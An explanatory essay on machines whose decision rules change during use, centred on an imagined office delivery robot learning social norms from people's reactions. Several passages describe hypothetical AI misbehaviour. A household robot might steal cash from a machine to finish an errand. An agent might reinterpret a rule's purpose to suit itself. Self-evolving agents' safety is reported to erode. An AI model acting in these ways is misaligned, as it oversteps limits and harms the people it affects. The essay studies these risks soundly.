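# Learning socially acceptable behaviour in machines whose decision making keeps changing during operation

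## What it means for a machine to keep changing its decisions in use

Most machines that make decisions follow a rule that their makers fixed before release, so people use the same version that engineers tested and corrected. Some machines, however, keep learning while people use them. A robot or program of this kind may handle the same request one way in March and another way in June, even though nobody has reprogrammed it.

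At a developmental robotics conference in Tokyo, Rolf, Crook and Steil (2018) asked in *From social interaction to ethical AI* how a machine can be socially acceptable if its decision making keeps changing during operation, and whether anything can confine the changes to acceptable behaviour. The question arises because designers can make sure that an ordinary product behaves ethically, but machines that change through contact with people after release "cannot be vetted in just the same way", according to the University of Oxford's notice of a talk on the paper (*From social interaction to ethical AI*, 2019). The speaker also objected that the debate on machine ethics had focused on moral dilemmas that divide even humans, and proposed the more modest standard of what people find socially acceptable, which the machine would have to work out from their reactions. The TAS Functionality Node,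 a group of engineers, ethicists and social scientists at the University of Bristol, has since taken up the problem, studying how a system's ability to adapt changes the way people trust, specify, verify and regulate it.

### Decision rules, fixed and learning

A delivery robot in an office might carry parcels to people's desks. On arrival, it has to decide whether to speak up at once or leave the parcel on a side table and go. Its sensors register whether the door is open, whether the person is on the phone and what time it is. People thank the robot, ignore it, snap at it, or ask the facilities manager to keep it off their floor. The robot uses these reactions to adjust when it interrupts.

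A *decision rule* is whatever in a machine turns a situation into an action. In the robot, this includes a trained model, any stored notes about particular people, the software it calls on (such as the staff calendar) and the written instructions it runs under. In machine learning, the decision rule is called a "policy". The rule may give probabilities instead of a single action. For example, the robot might speak up seven times in ten when the door is open.

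A *fixed machine* is one whose decision rule stays as released until its maker replaces it. Engineers also call it "locked", and the US aviation regulator calls it "learned AI". The regulator's term fits because a fixed machine may have learned a great deal before release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the practice "train-then-fix" and give AlphaGo as an example. AlphaGo trained for a long time, then beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with its policy held constant. The large language models behind chatbots follow the same pattern. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that their weights, the internal numbers set during training, are frozen once the model is in service, so telling the model it did a good job does not change them.

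*Learning in operation* is a change in a machine's decision rule caused by the machine's own experience in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts this with ordinary practice, using an imaginary coding assistant. Ordinarily, the maker trains, freezes, evaluates and releases the assistant, and people use the frozen version for months. If the assistant learns in operation, training and use become a single process with no agreed end.

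### Reward and reinforcement learning

Many machines that learn from reactions use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error. After an action, the machine receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well things went. The machine tries actions without being shown the right one, keeps an estimate of the reward each brings in each kind of situation, and comes to choose those with higher estimates more often.

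The robot's arithmetic could be very simple. Suppose thanks count as +1, an irritated "not now" counts as −1, and leaving the parcel on the side table counts as 0. For people typing with their door open, the robot's current estimate for speaking up is 0.5, so it speaks up. After each reaction it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it has just received:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

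One irritated answer takes the estimate from 0.5 to 0.35. Three more take it to about −0.02, which is below the 0 for leaving the parcel, and from then on the robot leaves the parcel. The situation is the same as it was on Monday and the action is different. Four cross people have changed the decision rule. (A robot that had stopped speaking up altogether would also stop finding out whether people still minded, so learners of this kind usually try the less favoured action now and then. The name for this is exploration.)

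The 0.1 in the formula is the *step size*. If the designer lets it shrink to zero over time, the estimates settle and the robot becomes a fixed machine. If it stays at 0.1, the estimates never settle. A given reaction then keeps about a third of its original weight after ten more reactions and about an eighth after twenty, so the robot adapts to how people in the office have reacted recently, even if they were just bad-tempered that week.

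Behdin and colleagues argue that a step size above zero is usually right because the world a machine works in keeps changing. Their reasons also apply to the office robot. The robot's own conduct changes people, and someone it has startled twice may start closing the door. Wheels wear, departments move, and management may decide that quiet matters more than speed. The robot may also meet situations that its training didn't cover, such as a fire drill or a colleague in tears. Behdin and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the environment kept switching, and a learner with a constant step size consistently did better than one that converged.

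They limit the claim, though, to what they call measurable deployment, where no rule available to the machine is best in every situation and the machine still receives a trustworthy reward after release. This excludes a checkers program that has provably solved the game, since it gains nothing from further learning. Ride completions and accepted code suggestions probably qualify as such rewards. Their doubtful example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which is fully scored in the factory but gets only sporadic feedback in a home. The office robot looks more like the vacuum cleaner, since most people who dislike an interruption say nothing.

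Much reinforcement learning happens before a machine is released, so its use does not show that the machine learns in operation. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual last stage in building a language model. Developers collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences as a reward, and adjust the language model to score well on that reward, after which they generally stop training it.

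### The update formula and its four routes

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote down what happens when the learning does not stop. They were concerned with agents, meaning programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by calling on other software, and their experiments found that such changes can erode an agent's safety. The formula is

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

or in words: next rule = f(current rule, what happened, feedback). Here θ is everything in the agent that can change. The letter τ stands for the trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in the task just finished. The feedback r may come from outside or from the agent's own assessment of its work. The function f does the updating, and after each task its output becomes the input for the next round. The estimate in the robot's arithmetic is a tiny θ, and the line that moves it by a tenth is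 an f.

Designers choose f, and according to Shao and colleagues they usually aim to maximise total utility over a run of tasks, where utility typically measures performance. The formula does not refer to acceptability. If the robot's feedback consists of parcels delivered per hour, f receives no information about people's annoyance, and the robot can become steadily more of a nuisance while its delivery rate improves.

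They divide θ into four parts, and a change can come through any of them:

- **Model.** The agent retrains its own weights, for instance on tasks that it has set itself or on the steps where it recently failed. In the robot, the network that estimates how people will react would change.
- **Memory.** The agent stores records of past tasks, or lessons drawn from them, and consults them later. The robot might keep a note that the person in room 214 does not like company before ten.
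- **Tools.** The agent writes small programs and keeps them for reuse, or fetches other people's from the internet. The robot might write itself a script that reads calendars and guesses who is free.
- **Workflow.** The order and division of the work changes. The robot might begin to send a message first and speak up only if nobody answers.

Only the model route changes the weights, so an inspector who checked the robot's network every week would find no sign of the note, the script or the new habit of sending messages.

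### Where the definition is hard to apply

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 changes its output all day but never changes its rule, so varying behaviour does not show that a machine is learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) shows that distinguishing learning from other changes in behaviour is harder than it looks. The paper defines an agent as a function from everything it has done and observed to probabilities for its next action. By this definition even a learning machine is one constant function, because its design settles in advance how it would respond to any history. To recover the idea of learning, the paper describes an agent as switching among simpler rules, but it then proves that for every agent, infinitely many sets of simpler rules fit this description. Even the thermostat counts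 as a machine that never stops learning if it is described as switching between "always heat" and "never heat".

Whether a machine is still learning depends on what counts as its rule. Since the concern here is vetting, it makes sense to define the rule as what a tester could examine on the day of release, which is how the machine, with its parts and records as they are that day, responds to a given situation. The machine has learned in operation if experience during use has changed its response to the same situation, or the probability of each response. By this definition the thermostat does not learn, provided that the tester counts the state of the boiler as part of the situation (at 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature last crossed). Changes caused by wear do not count as learning either, as in the industrial arm mentioned by Behdin and colleagues,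 whose joints degrade until its accuracy drifts.

A language model that writes notes to itself and later obeys them is harder to classify. By the tester's criterion it is learning in operation, even though its weights are constant and one could call the notes just more input, like the temperature. A robot that has written "do not disturb room 214 before ten" will treat that room differently every morning because of its own experience. Some technical work draws the boundary in the same place. *Learning, Fast and Slow* treats a model's parameters as "slow" weights and the text supplied to it as "fast" ones. Behdin and colleagues accept in principle that learning from text in this way can be a continual learning rule, though they leave open whether a limited span of text can carry enough experience to work well. The note counts as learning because it lasts beyond the task and the machine wrote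 it. This excludes a remark that vanishes at the end of a conversation, which is part of the situation, and a preference that the facilities manager types into a settings page, which is configuration.

Now suppose the robot's manufacturer retrains it every night on the day's reactions from all its customers and installs the new version by morning. No robot alters itself, and each version stays fixed for a day. Yet people on the third floor meet a different version on Tuesday than on Monday, and it may interrupt them less because of complaints in a building they have never visited. Behdin and colleagues treat periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule, but distinguish cases by what triggers it. If people decide when and how to update, the adaptation happens outside the machine, whereas a system that triggers its own retraining can count as a continual learner. That distinction seems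 right. When engineers choose the data, look at the result and decide to release it, the product is a succession of fixed machines. But the product as a whole (the model together with the machinery that retrains it) learns in operation if customers' reactions are used to retrain the model and the new version goes into service with nobody deciding on the particular change.

Some products already come close to changing their decisions in use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor updates Composer, a model that writes and edits code. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and puts it into service if the results are good. The cycle takes about five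 hours. Each version stays fixed while it is in service, but users encounter a series of versions, each shaped by how people used the one before.

### Which systems learn in operation in 2026

Most deployed language models still do not keep changing in use, at least in their weights. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* describes them as "mostly static artifacts", and Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* says a deployed system is often no better on day 500 than on day one, however many logs it has collected. The laboratories want to change this. In a record of an investor meeting reported in EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026), the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes continual learning as central to its research. DeepSeek has not confirmed the record.

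Learning in operation has reached ordinary users through memory. OpenAI gives ChatGPT a background process called dreaming, which learns from many conversations and writes the program's memory of a user without being asked. The user can read a summary of this memory. OpenAI introduced a more capable version in June 2026, and Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that it would go to paying subscribers in the United States and then to free users within weeks.

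Anthropic's service for companies that build agents has a related feature, also called memory. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that developers can export and manage. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes an added process that runs on a schedule, looks through past sessions for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, and revises the files to reflect them. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports that the process reads the existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and stale entries, and builds a new memory while leaving the old one intact. Developers choose whether the new memory takes effect automatically or a person reviews it before the agent uses it.

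So far, learning through tools is mainly used by enthusiasts and developers. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* writes "skills", which are stored procedures for tasks it has met, improves them as it uses them, and keeps a memory across sessions. Users can share skills, so a procedure developed by one copy may end up in another. Workflow learning is the hardest to find in products. Shao and colleagues' example, AFlow, is a research system that uses feedback from trial runs to search for better arrangements of steps. Anthropic's dreaming comes close, since the patterns it extracts include workflows that several agents have converged on, but these reach the agents through memory.

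The model itself changes during use in a few places where feedback is plentiful and quick. Since 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft has used a system that updates its estimates from the outcomes of its own matches between drivers and riders. Behdin and colleagues credit it with over $30 million in extra yearly revenue. Cursor began retraining its model Composer during use in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. The retraining used a great deal of data and brought modest gains. In a comparison on live users, it raised the share of Composer's edits that survive in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

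Most physical robots are still trained before delivery and fixed afterwards, so an office robot built today would more likely adapt by keeping notes than by retraining its network. Cursor's older product Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit as they type, is the closest thing in wide use to a robot that retrains during operation. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and it takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect fresh training data from it. Each suggestion is a small interruption, and Tab learns when to make one partly from how people responded to the last few million. Behdin and colleagues report that this learning led Tab to show 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

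## What counts as socially acceptable behaviour

A machine's behaviour is *socially acceptable* if the people it affects tolerate or approve of it under the norms of the setting. Tolerance is enough, so an office delivery robot can behave acceptably even if a worker sighs when it arrives, as long as the worker regards deliveries as part of office life. The definition refers to norms because people also react for private reasons. If the worker has slept badly and snaps at the robot for arriving at its usual hour, that is poor evidence that the robot did anything unacceptable.

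The people affected include many who never give the robot an order, such as the colleague at the next desk and the cleaner who finds it parked across the corridor at night. Their tolerance counts as acceptance only if they know what the robot is doing. If it records conversations while it waits and nobody has noticed, the lack of complaints does not make the recording acceptable.

A *social norm* is a shared expectation in a group about how to behave in a given situation, upheld by approval and disapproval. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm more exactly as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do too. By this definition, queuing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because people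 don't demand it of each other.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) put more weight on the reactions. They count behaviour as normative when a group's conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. Malle and colleagues allow for a norm that people follow so well that nobody has ever had to enforce it. Such a norm produces no reactions, so a machine that learns from reactions has nothing to learn it from.

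### How acceptability differs from legality, safety, morality, satisfaction and conformity

*When Exceptions Are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) ranks a society's rules by what happens to people who break them. People who ignore a convention, such as walking on the right, face mild pressure to conform. The group may shun those who break a norm, for example by wearing shoes into a Hindu temple. Laws, which are written down, rank highest. A robot that pushes in front of people waiting for the lift breaks no law, but people in most offices would not tolerate it for long. Conversely, a street delivery robot that crosses an empty road against a red light may be breaking the law, even though the pedestrians around it do the same and don't mind.

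Physical safety is also not enough to make behaviour socially acceptable. Olson (2025) gives the example of a voice assistant that does not recognise that it should not announce the weather forecast while its owner is asleep, although the forecast would injure no one. Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, list predictability, control and feedback among the things people want from autonomous systems besides safety. Predictability is hard to maintain in a machine that keeps learning. Staff who are used to a robot that knocks may dislike finding it silent in the doorway, even if they would have been happy with a silent robot from the start.

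Socially acceptable behaviour can be morally wrong. Suppose the robot delivers to managers first and cleaning staff last, whatever the parcel, and everyone, including the cleaners, is too used to this order to mind. The robot's behaviour is acceptable in that building but still unfair.

*User satisfaction* concerns only the person the machine serves. Someone in a shared room may love having parcels announced at full volume while five colleagues find it irritating. Satisfaction is easier to measure because the user gives the ratings, but the definition of socially acceptable behaviour includes the other people affected, such as these colleagues.

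Norms attach to roles, so conformity, meaning doing what others do, is not always socially acceptable. A robot that joined staff at the coffee machine in gossiping about who came in late would be conforming, but most of them would be appalled. Malle and colleagues describe how a machine that learns only by watching a classroom would conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the rules, because the teacher does not behave like the students.

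### The argument for aiming at acceptability

Rolf, Crook and Steil argued for acceptability on three grounds: people disagree about ethics, a technology in practice comes into use when society accepts it, and norms are local. On this view, designers cannot wait for an agreed ethical theory because there will never be one.

People disagree about manners as well as moral dilemmas. One much-discussed case is a delivery robot that needs the same lift as a person. In interviews reported by the New Statesman, people felt that a robot on a routine errand should let the human go first, with words such as "Go ahead. I will ride the next one." They agreed less when the robot was carrying urgent mail. Malle and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked people to name the norms of everyday scenes. Among the eight leading norms, agreement ranged from 94% for the most widely shared to 21% for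 the eighth. The low figure probably overstates the disagreement, since people who don't mention a norm may still hold it. Even so, nearly everyone seems to agree on the central norms, such as that a robot may not trip people up for fun, while people dispute the marginal ones, much as they do in ethics.

Leibo and colleagues argue that societies work even though their members want different things, because they have ways of settling and preventing conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. They reject the view that people share some deep objective and disagree only through misunderstanding. Two co-workers can both accept that the robot waits outside a meeting, one out of respect for rank and the other because its wheels squeak. This approach has an advantage over asking a designer to settle the ethics first, because people need to agree only on the conduct and not on the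 reason for it.

The claim that people's acceptance decides which machines survive is true of a household that can return a robot to the shop. It is less true of an office where management bought the robot and the staff have to live with it, and regulators also keep some products out whatever buyers think. Nor does acceptance make the surviving machines good. The claim does support the practical point that a machine people reject cannot do its job. Menon makes this argument in *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* about robots that help people live independently. Such a robot may warn its user that the cooker is still on or that it is time for a pill, but the warning is useless if the user finds the robot so objectionable that they ignore it. Menon describes a preliminary study in which 30 people solved as many Sudoku puzzles as they could in a house fitted out for robot experiments,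 while a robot alerted them to hazards. The robot was either socially credible or openly broke social norms. Menon presents the study as showing a link between social credibility and safety, though 30 people in a test house are weak evidence for a claim about years of living with a machine.

The evidence that norms are local is stronger. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in places such as a boardroom or on a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one place. However, the question invites specific answers, since people asked about a jogging path do not think to mention that one shouldn't steal. The figure is therefore consistent with a world that has thousands of local norms and a few general ones that people leave unstated. General principles alone would not be enough for a machine in such a world, but it would not necessarily have to learn the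 local norms during operation, since somebody might write them down for it beforehand.

In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle argues that a robot should learn the norms of its community, as newborn children do. A care robot would learn how to behave in its own old people's home and would not need to know how to behave in a kindergarten. The comparison is sensible but limited, because children can grow up to reject what their community taught them, and nobody is planning to give a delivery robot that ability.

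### Unjust norms, silent people and shared rooms

A community may accept injustice. Leibo and colleagues concede that a shared sense of what is appropriate helps people cooperate but can also stabilise bad behaviour. A robot usher in a segregated American theatre would have learned to send black visitors to the balcony, and the rest of the audience would have approved.

The definition of acceptability deals with part of this objection. The visitors in the balcony were the people most affected, and they put up with segregation because protest was dangerous. Sarathy and colleagues point out that the law treats consent as a state of mind, separate from the words or gestures that signal it. If tolerance is also a state of mind, giving in to a threat does not count as tolerance, and the usher's conduct was never acceptable to everyone it affected. Cases like that of the cleaners who always get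 their parcels last are harder, because the people who lose out have come to accept it.

Taylor Olson has the best reply to the worry that a machine might learn seriously wrong norms. Olson argues that a system which learns norms purely from people can be ethical only if it happens to learn from the right people, and would therefore give it moral guard rails, basic norms that it keeps whatever the people around it say. Somebody has to choose these guard rails, which brings back the disagreement about ethics that Rolf, Crook and Steil wanted to avoid. But that disagreement is now limited to a short list of serious wrongs, where people disagree least, and the machine can still follow local norms on the thousands of questions about when to speak and where to stand. Social acceptability can then guide behaviour within moral limits, but it can't replace them.

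Leibo and colleagues are suspicious of designers skipping local norms and aiming directly at moral rightness, because one group may end up imposing its values on the others. Designers' moral views are also shaped by where they grew up. A theatre owner in the segregated South who wrote the usher's moral principles by hand would probably have written principles no better than the audience's norms.

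Unjust norms create a further difficulty when a machine keeps learning. According to Malle and colleagues, people sometimes still strongly demand a norm after many have stopped following it. A robot that relies mainly on complaints would learn from those who defend the old norm but not from those who have quietly dropped it. A few thousand such robots in offices could prolong a norm that was already in decline.

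Some people the robot harms say nothing or are not there to complain. The robot may block the night cleaner's way at eleven and return to its charging bay before anyone can complain. A trainee who hates being interrupted may not dare to say so in front of the manager who ordered the robot. Silence is ambiguous even among confident people. Malle and colleagues observe that nobody gets praised for standing in line, and that people express disapproval less often in societies where most people follow the norms. The robot receives zero reward in a quiet office whether the people there are content or intimidated.

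A machine should treat the reactions it receives as evidence of what people accept, not as the definition of acceptability. There is other evidence too. The consequences of an act are visible even when the people it harms stay quiet, so a robot could register that the cleaner had to drag a trolley round it, and its owner can ask the night shift. The law's treatment of *apparent consent* is a useful model. Sarathy and colleagues illustrate the term with a nurse who takes the blood pressure of a patient who dislikes being touched. The nurse doesn't know this and reasonably believes the patient has agreed. That belief may excuse the nurse, but the patient still didn't want to be touched. A robot that takes silence as acceptance is at best in the nurse's position, and only if its belief is reasonable, which it is not in an office where trainees are afraid of the manager.

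Groups with different norms may also share a room. If one team works in silence and the team at the other end talks all day, a robot cannot simply follow Malle's advice to adopt the norms of the community, because there are two communities. It might compromise by speaking quietly, but that would probably satisfy neither team.

When norms conflict, it helps that people care about some more than others. The talkative team is used to speech but hardly insists on it, whereas the silent team minds it a great deal, so the robot does least harm by delivering silently to everyone. However, if it always gives way to the team that minds more, the teams may learn to mind more. People who share a space usually also have norms for handling their differences, such as asking first or taking turns. In the disputed case from the lift interviews, people could not agree on who should go first, but the most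 popular course was for the robot to explain that its errand was urgent and ask whether the person was in a hurry. The least popular were to order people out of the way or just to stand there. Asking or taking turns won't settle every conflict. If one group wants the robot in the room and the other wants it gone, for instance, somebody with authority over the room has to decide.

### What competence with norms requires

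A machine can behave acceptably without any representation of norms. For example, a robot that leaves every parcel on the side table and never speaks would offend few people. Once a machine's situations vary too much for one harmless routine, it needs *norm competence*, which is the ability to represent norms, activate the right ones, learn new ones and update them.

Malle and colleagues represent a norm as D(A, C), a number between 0 and 1 for an action A in a context C. A value of 0 means that the community prohibits the action, 0.5 means that it permits the action, and 1 means that it prescribes the action. Values in between represent weaker demands, such as "frowned upon" below 0.5 and "suggested" above it. The agent also estimates how many people follow the norm, and this estimate can be included as an uncertainty interval around the number. In an invented example, speaking up to a person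 at an open door might have a value of 0.6, with an interval from 0.4 to 0.8 because staff differ. Speaking up to someone on the phone might have a value of 0.1, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.15.

A robot can use these numbers to choose between conflicting norms. Suppose that handing over an urgent parcel in person has a value of 0.95, and the recipient is on the phone. If the penalty for breaking a norm is its distance from 0.5, leaving the parcel elsewhere has a penalty of 0.45 and interrupting has a penalty of 0.4, so the robot should interrupt, by a slight margin. A more capable robot would look for an action that breaks neither norm, such as waiting in the doorway with the parcel in view until the call ends.

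The robot's running estimate of reward is not a norm in this sense, although it is also a number attached to an action in a context. According to Malle and colleagues, machines that learn only how to act in line with people's reactions can express that one action came out best, but not whether the reason was a norm, a habit or somebody's passing desire. They also can't recognise that two norms conflict. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* adds that an agent with explicit norms can point to them when it justifies what it did. That is valuable in a machine whose decision rule keeps changing, since a facilities manager could ask which norm had changed and why. For Malle and colleagues, an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that the community follows and demands it, and acts as it does for that reason. By this standard, a robot that keeps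 quiet because speaking has brought it −1 too often isn't complying with a norm, even if its behaviour looks polite.

Activating a norm means calling it up when it is relevant. The agent may first identify the kind of situation it is in and then call up the norms for it, or single features, such as a phone at someone's ear, may each trigger their own norms. In 2019 Malle and colleagues thought that machines could not yet recognise situations that depend on who is doing what in which role. Language models have since changed this. Leibo and colleagues discuss an old puzzle about a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. A language model already has the information that a phone probably belongs to someone, and the robot's owner can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Leibo and colleagues say that such systems fail differently, more by losing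 track of their assigned role than by lacking common sense.

Malle and colleagues sort the evidence from which anyone, human or machine, learns a norm into four kinds:

- **Instruction.** Somebody states the norm, in speech or on a sign. This is clear but rare.
- **What people do.** Regular behaviour suggests a norm, but prohibitions hardly show up, because a person who obeys one does nothing visible.
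- **Consequences.** At an ice-cream stand, waiting in line costs the person who waits and benefits others, which points to a norm. Eating the ice cream benefits the eater, which points to a desire.
- **Approval and disapproval.** A telling-off reveals a prohibition, and its intensity shows how much people care. Praise says less, since it mostly goes to people who do more than the norm asks.

A robot needs more than one kind of evidence to learn what is acceptable. If it only watched people, it would miss most prohibitions, and if it relied only on their reactions, it would have to offend them to learn what to avoid. Malle and colleagues do not want machines to learn social norms by experimenting on the public, which makes the office robot's design questionable because it occasionally tries the less favoured action.

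Updating is hard because a reaction may reflect a norm or just one person's preference. Leibo and colleagues say that norms govern behaviour among strangers and no individual can change them alone, whereas friends and family adapt to their shared history, as when two friends take turns to pay for dinner. A note that the person in room 214 doesn't like company before ten is similarly specific to that person, so the robot should honour it in room 214 and infer nothing from it about the rest of the floor. If people in eleven of the twelve rooms make the same request, the floor probably has a norm.

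A competent agent must also be able to recognise when to break a norm. People generally prefer a robot to approach them from the front, and a designer could make this a rule. But Sarathy and colleagues point out that a robot may need to approach from behind to push someone out of the way of a car, and that the person would surely have agreed if there had been time to ask. The rule exists for the person's comfort and sense of security, and obeying it here would defeat that purpose. Arnold and Scheutz call this purpose the spirit of a norm, as opposed to its letter.

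The ability is also dangerous, because an agent that reasons about the purposes of rules can settle on a convenient one. It might decide that "do not disturb" is really about noise and, instead of knocking, roll silently up behind a person who wanted to be alone. In Sarathy and colleagues' account of apparent consent, the evidence for a reasonable belief comes from the person's own conduct, the conduct of others and the customs of the place. None of these would have supported the robot's theory about noise.

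### Personal distance, an offensive gesture and a football match

Rolf, Crook and Steil wanted to get away from dilemmas, and their own cases are much more ordinary, such as the distance that a robot should keep from people. Leibo and colleagues use how close to stand to a conversation partner as their example of an *implicit norm*, one that people agree on in particular instances but can't state as a single rule. Asking the staff for the correct number of centimetres therefore wouldn't help the robot. The distance also changes with the situation, since the robot has to come close to hand over a parcel and closer still in a full lift. The robot can instead learn from the half-step back that people take, often without noticing, when it has come too near. This suits learning in operation well because the signal is frequent, the errors are small, and the robot can correct them by a few centimetres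 at a time.

Another case is a gesture that offends in one culture and is harmless elsewhere. Gradual learning handles this badly. Suppose a manufacturer pools the reactions of all its customers, and 95 in every 100 like the gesture (+1) while five feel insulted (−1). The average reward is 0.9, so every robot in the fleet keeps insulting the five. The community has to be part of the context C, so that the same movement can be near 0 (prohibited) in one group and at 0.5 (permitted) in another. The robot then has to tell which group it is dealing with, and guessing a stranger's culture from their face is itself offensive. Because one group prohibits the gesture and the other only permits it, the robot can drop it altogether without breaking either group's norm. If one group prescribes what the other prohibits, dropping the gesture no longer works, and the robot has to ask or follow the other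 person's lead.

The last case is a household robot that joins a football match, where it should obey its teammates and not its opponents. At home, the robot does what family members ask. During the match, it should ignore the daughter when she shouts for the ball from the other team, even though she is a user making a request. She would not want the robot to comply, because a player who passes to anyone who shouts spoils the game for both sides. Family members also have no moral claim to the ball. The robot needs to know that a match is on, who is on which team, and that the teams no longer matter once the match ends.

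The robot must also follow the spirit of the norm. If the daughter shouts that a toddler has wandered onto the pitch, the robot should stop at once, because a player's right to ignore opponents applies only to moves in the game.

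## Whether a changing machine's norms can be fixed in advance

If a manufacturer could write down all the manners an office robot needs and keep them out of reach of the learning, vetting would be much easier. The robot could go on improving its routes and its timing, while its norms stayed the ones the testers had examined. Rolf, Crook and Steil argued that this would not work for a machine whose decisions keep changing. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

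1. The machine's decision rule changes while it is in use.
2. The machine can therefore enter situations that nobody programmed it for.
3. What the norms demand depends on the situation.
4. So the machine's compliance with norms must be able to change too.

Each step is plausible, but the premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. Norms can depend on the situation without changing. "Be quiet in the library and talk at the party" is a constant rule, and Malle and colleagues allow for such rules by including the context in D(A, C), the number they attach to an action. A fixed table of these numbers fails only when the machine meets a context that the table omits or gets wrong, so the argument depends almost entirely on the claim about situations nobody programmed for.

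The difficulty of fixing norms in advance has less to do with learning than it seems, because a machine can meet new situations without learning anything. A robot that doesn't learn is in a new situation if someone moves it from an office to a hospice, while one that learns only to take corners more smoothly stays within the situations it was built for. Learning does make surprises more likely. For example, once an office robot has learned that it can send a message before it knocks, norms about messages apply to it, such as not sending them in the middle of the night.

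If the table fails, the manufacturer, rather than the machine, could correct it by sending out new norms every month. The premises therefore show at most that somebody must be able to change the norms after release. Showing that the machine itself must learn them requires the further premise that the manufacturer would be too slow, or too far from the third floor, to know what the people there expect.

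Rolf and Crook admit in *What if*, an earlier paper on robots that create their own goals, that no example could prove a rule was impossible to program in advance, because anyone who offers the example has already thought of the case. But their examples make it plausible that a robot built for one purpose will lack the norms needed for another. In one, an owner sends a household robot to fetch money from a cash machine. At home the robot may pick up any object its owner wants, so it may have no concept of possession. A robot without that concept would treat stealing the money as another way to finish the errand if the cash machine didn't pay out.

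### Constant rules for a confined machine

A constant rule can govern a learner that changes, provided that the learner stays within an activity the rule covers. A self-driving car might keep learning how to brake gently or judge a gap in traffic, and the same traffic law would apply to every version of it. Rolf, Crook and Steil concede this case, as long as the car does nothing except drive. Driving suits the objection unusually well, since the activity has clear edges and legislators have already written down most of what matters. (They haven't written down all of it. A car can obey every traffic law and still infuriate everyone behind it.)

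A designer could try to confine the office robot in the same way, by allowing it only to knock, speak, wait or leave the parcel and having a fixed check outside the learning part block everything else. This would prevent messages at three in the morning, but also messages at ten, which some staff might have preferred to a knock. Restricting the robot's actions does not restrict the situations it meets. It may still find a colleague in tears, and the designer has to have decided beforehand whether it should speak or leave the parcel.

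How well confinement works therefore depends more on how varied the setting is than on how much the machine learns. It works well for a car or a warehouse robot behind a fence, but poorly for a machine that people bought to help with whatever tasks arise.

### Norms written out and checked by proof

Fixed norms can be much subtler than "never enter a room with a closed door". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users write rules with built-in exceptions. Its example is a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. The robot must tell the user that it is mealtime within ten minutes, or remind them later if they are busy. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call for emergency support within four minutes, but if the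 user does not agree to the call, it must not call during that time. It must also make a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

The last two rules can conflict. If a user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off soon afterwards, one rule requires a call that the other forbids. A *model checker*, a program that searches through the states a system can reach, found the conflict. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute.

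Rolf and Crook gave three reasons for thinking rule sets impractical: nobody can anticipate every circumstance; simple rules work badly when every option is bad or the matter is too subtle to state compactly; and a growing set of rules gets harder to keep consistent. Software can now do much of the checking for inconsistencies, and "unless" clauses capture some of the subtlety. But unanticipated circumstances remain a problem, because a model checker searches only the situations that somebody has specified.

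Bad options also turn out to be manageable if the designer ranks them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, programmed the controller of an unmanned aircraft with a list of things to avoid, each with a number for how serious it is. When the controller's ordinary plans run out, it asks a planner for new ones, and the planner labels each with the items it might violate. The controller picks the plan whose worst violation is the least serious. In one scenario the brakes fail on the runway:

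| Option | What it risks (seriousness) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to the aircraft itself (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to the aircraft itself (1), a member of staff (3) |
| Carry straight on | A manned aircraft crossing ahead (4) |

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) uses a model checker to verify a controller's choices when an intruder aircraft keeps coming head on. The model checker checked every order in which the available plans might be tried and fail. It proved that whenever the controller chose a plan with a violation, every plan it had not yet tried involved a violation at least as serious. The search covered 54 states and took under half a minute for each property. The paper's general result is that the agent carries out the most ethical plan available, but only "to the best of its beliefs".

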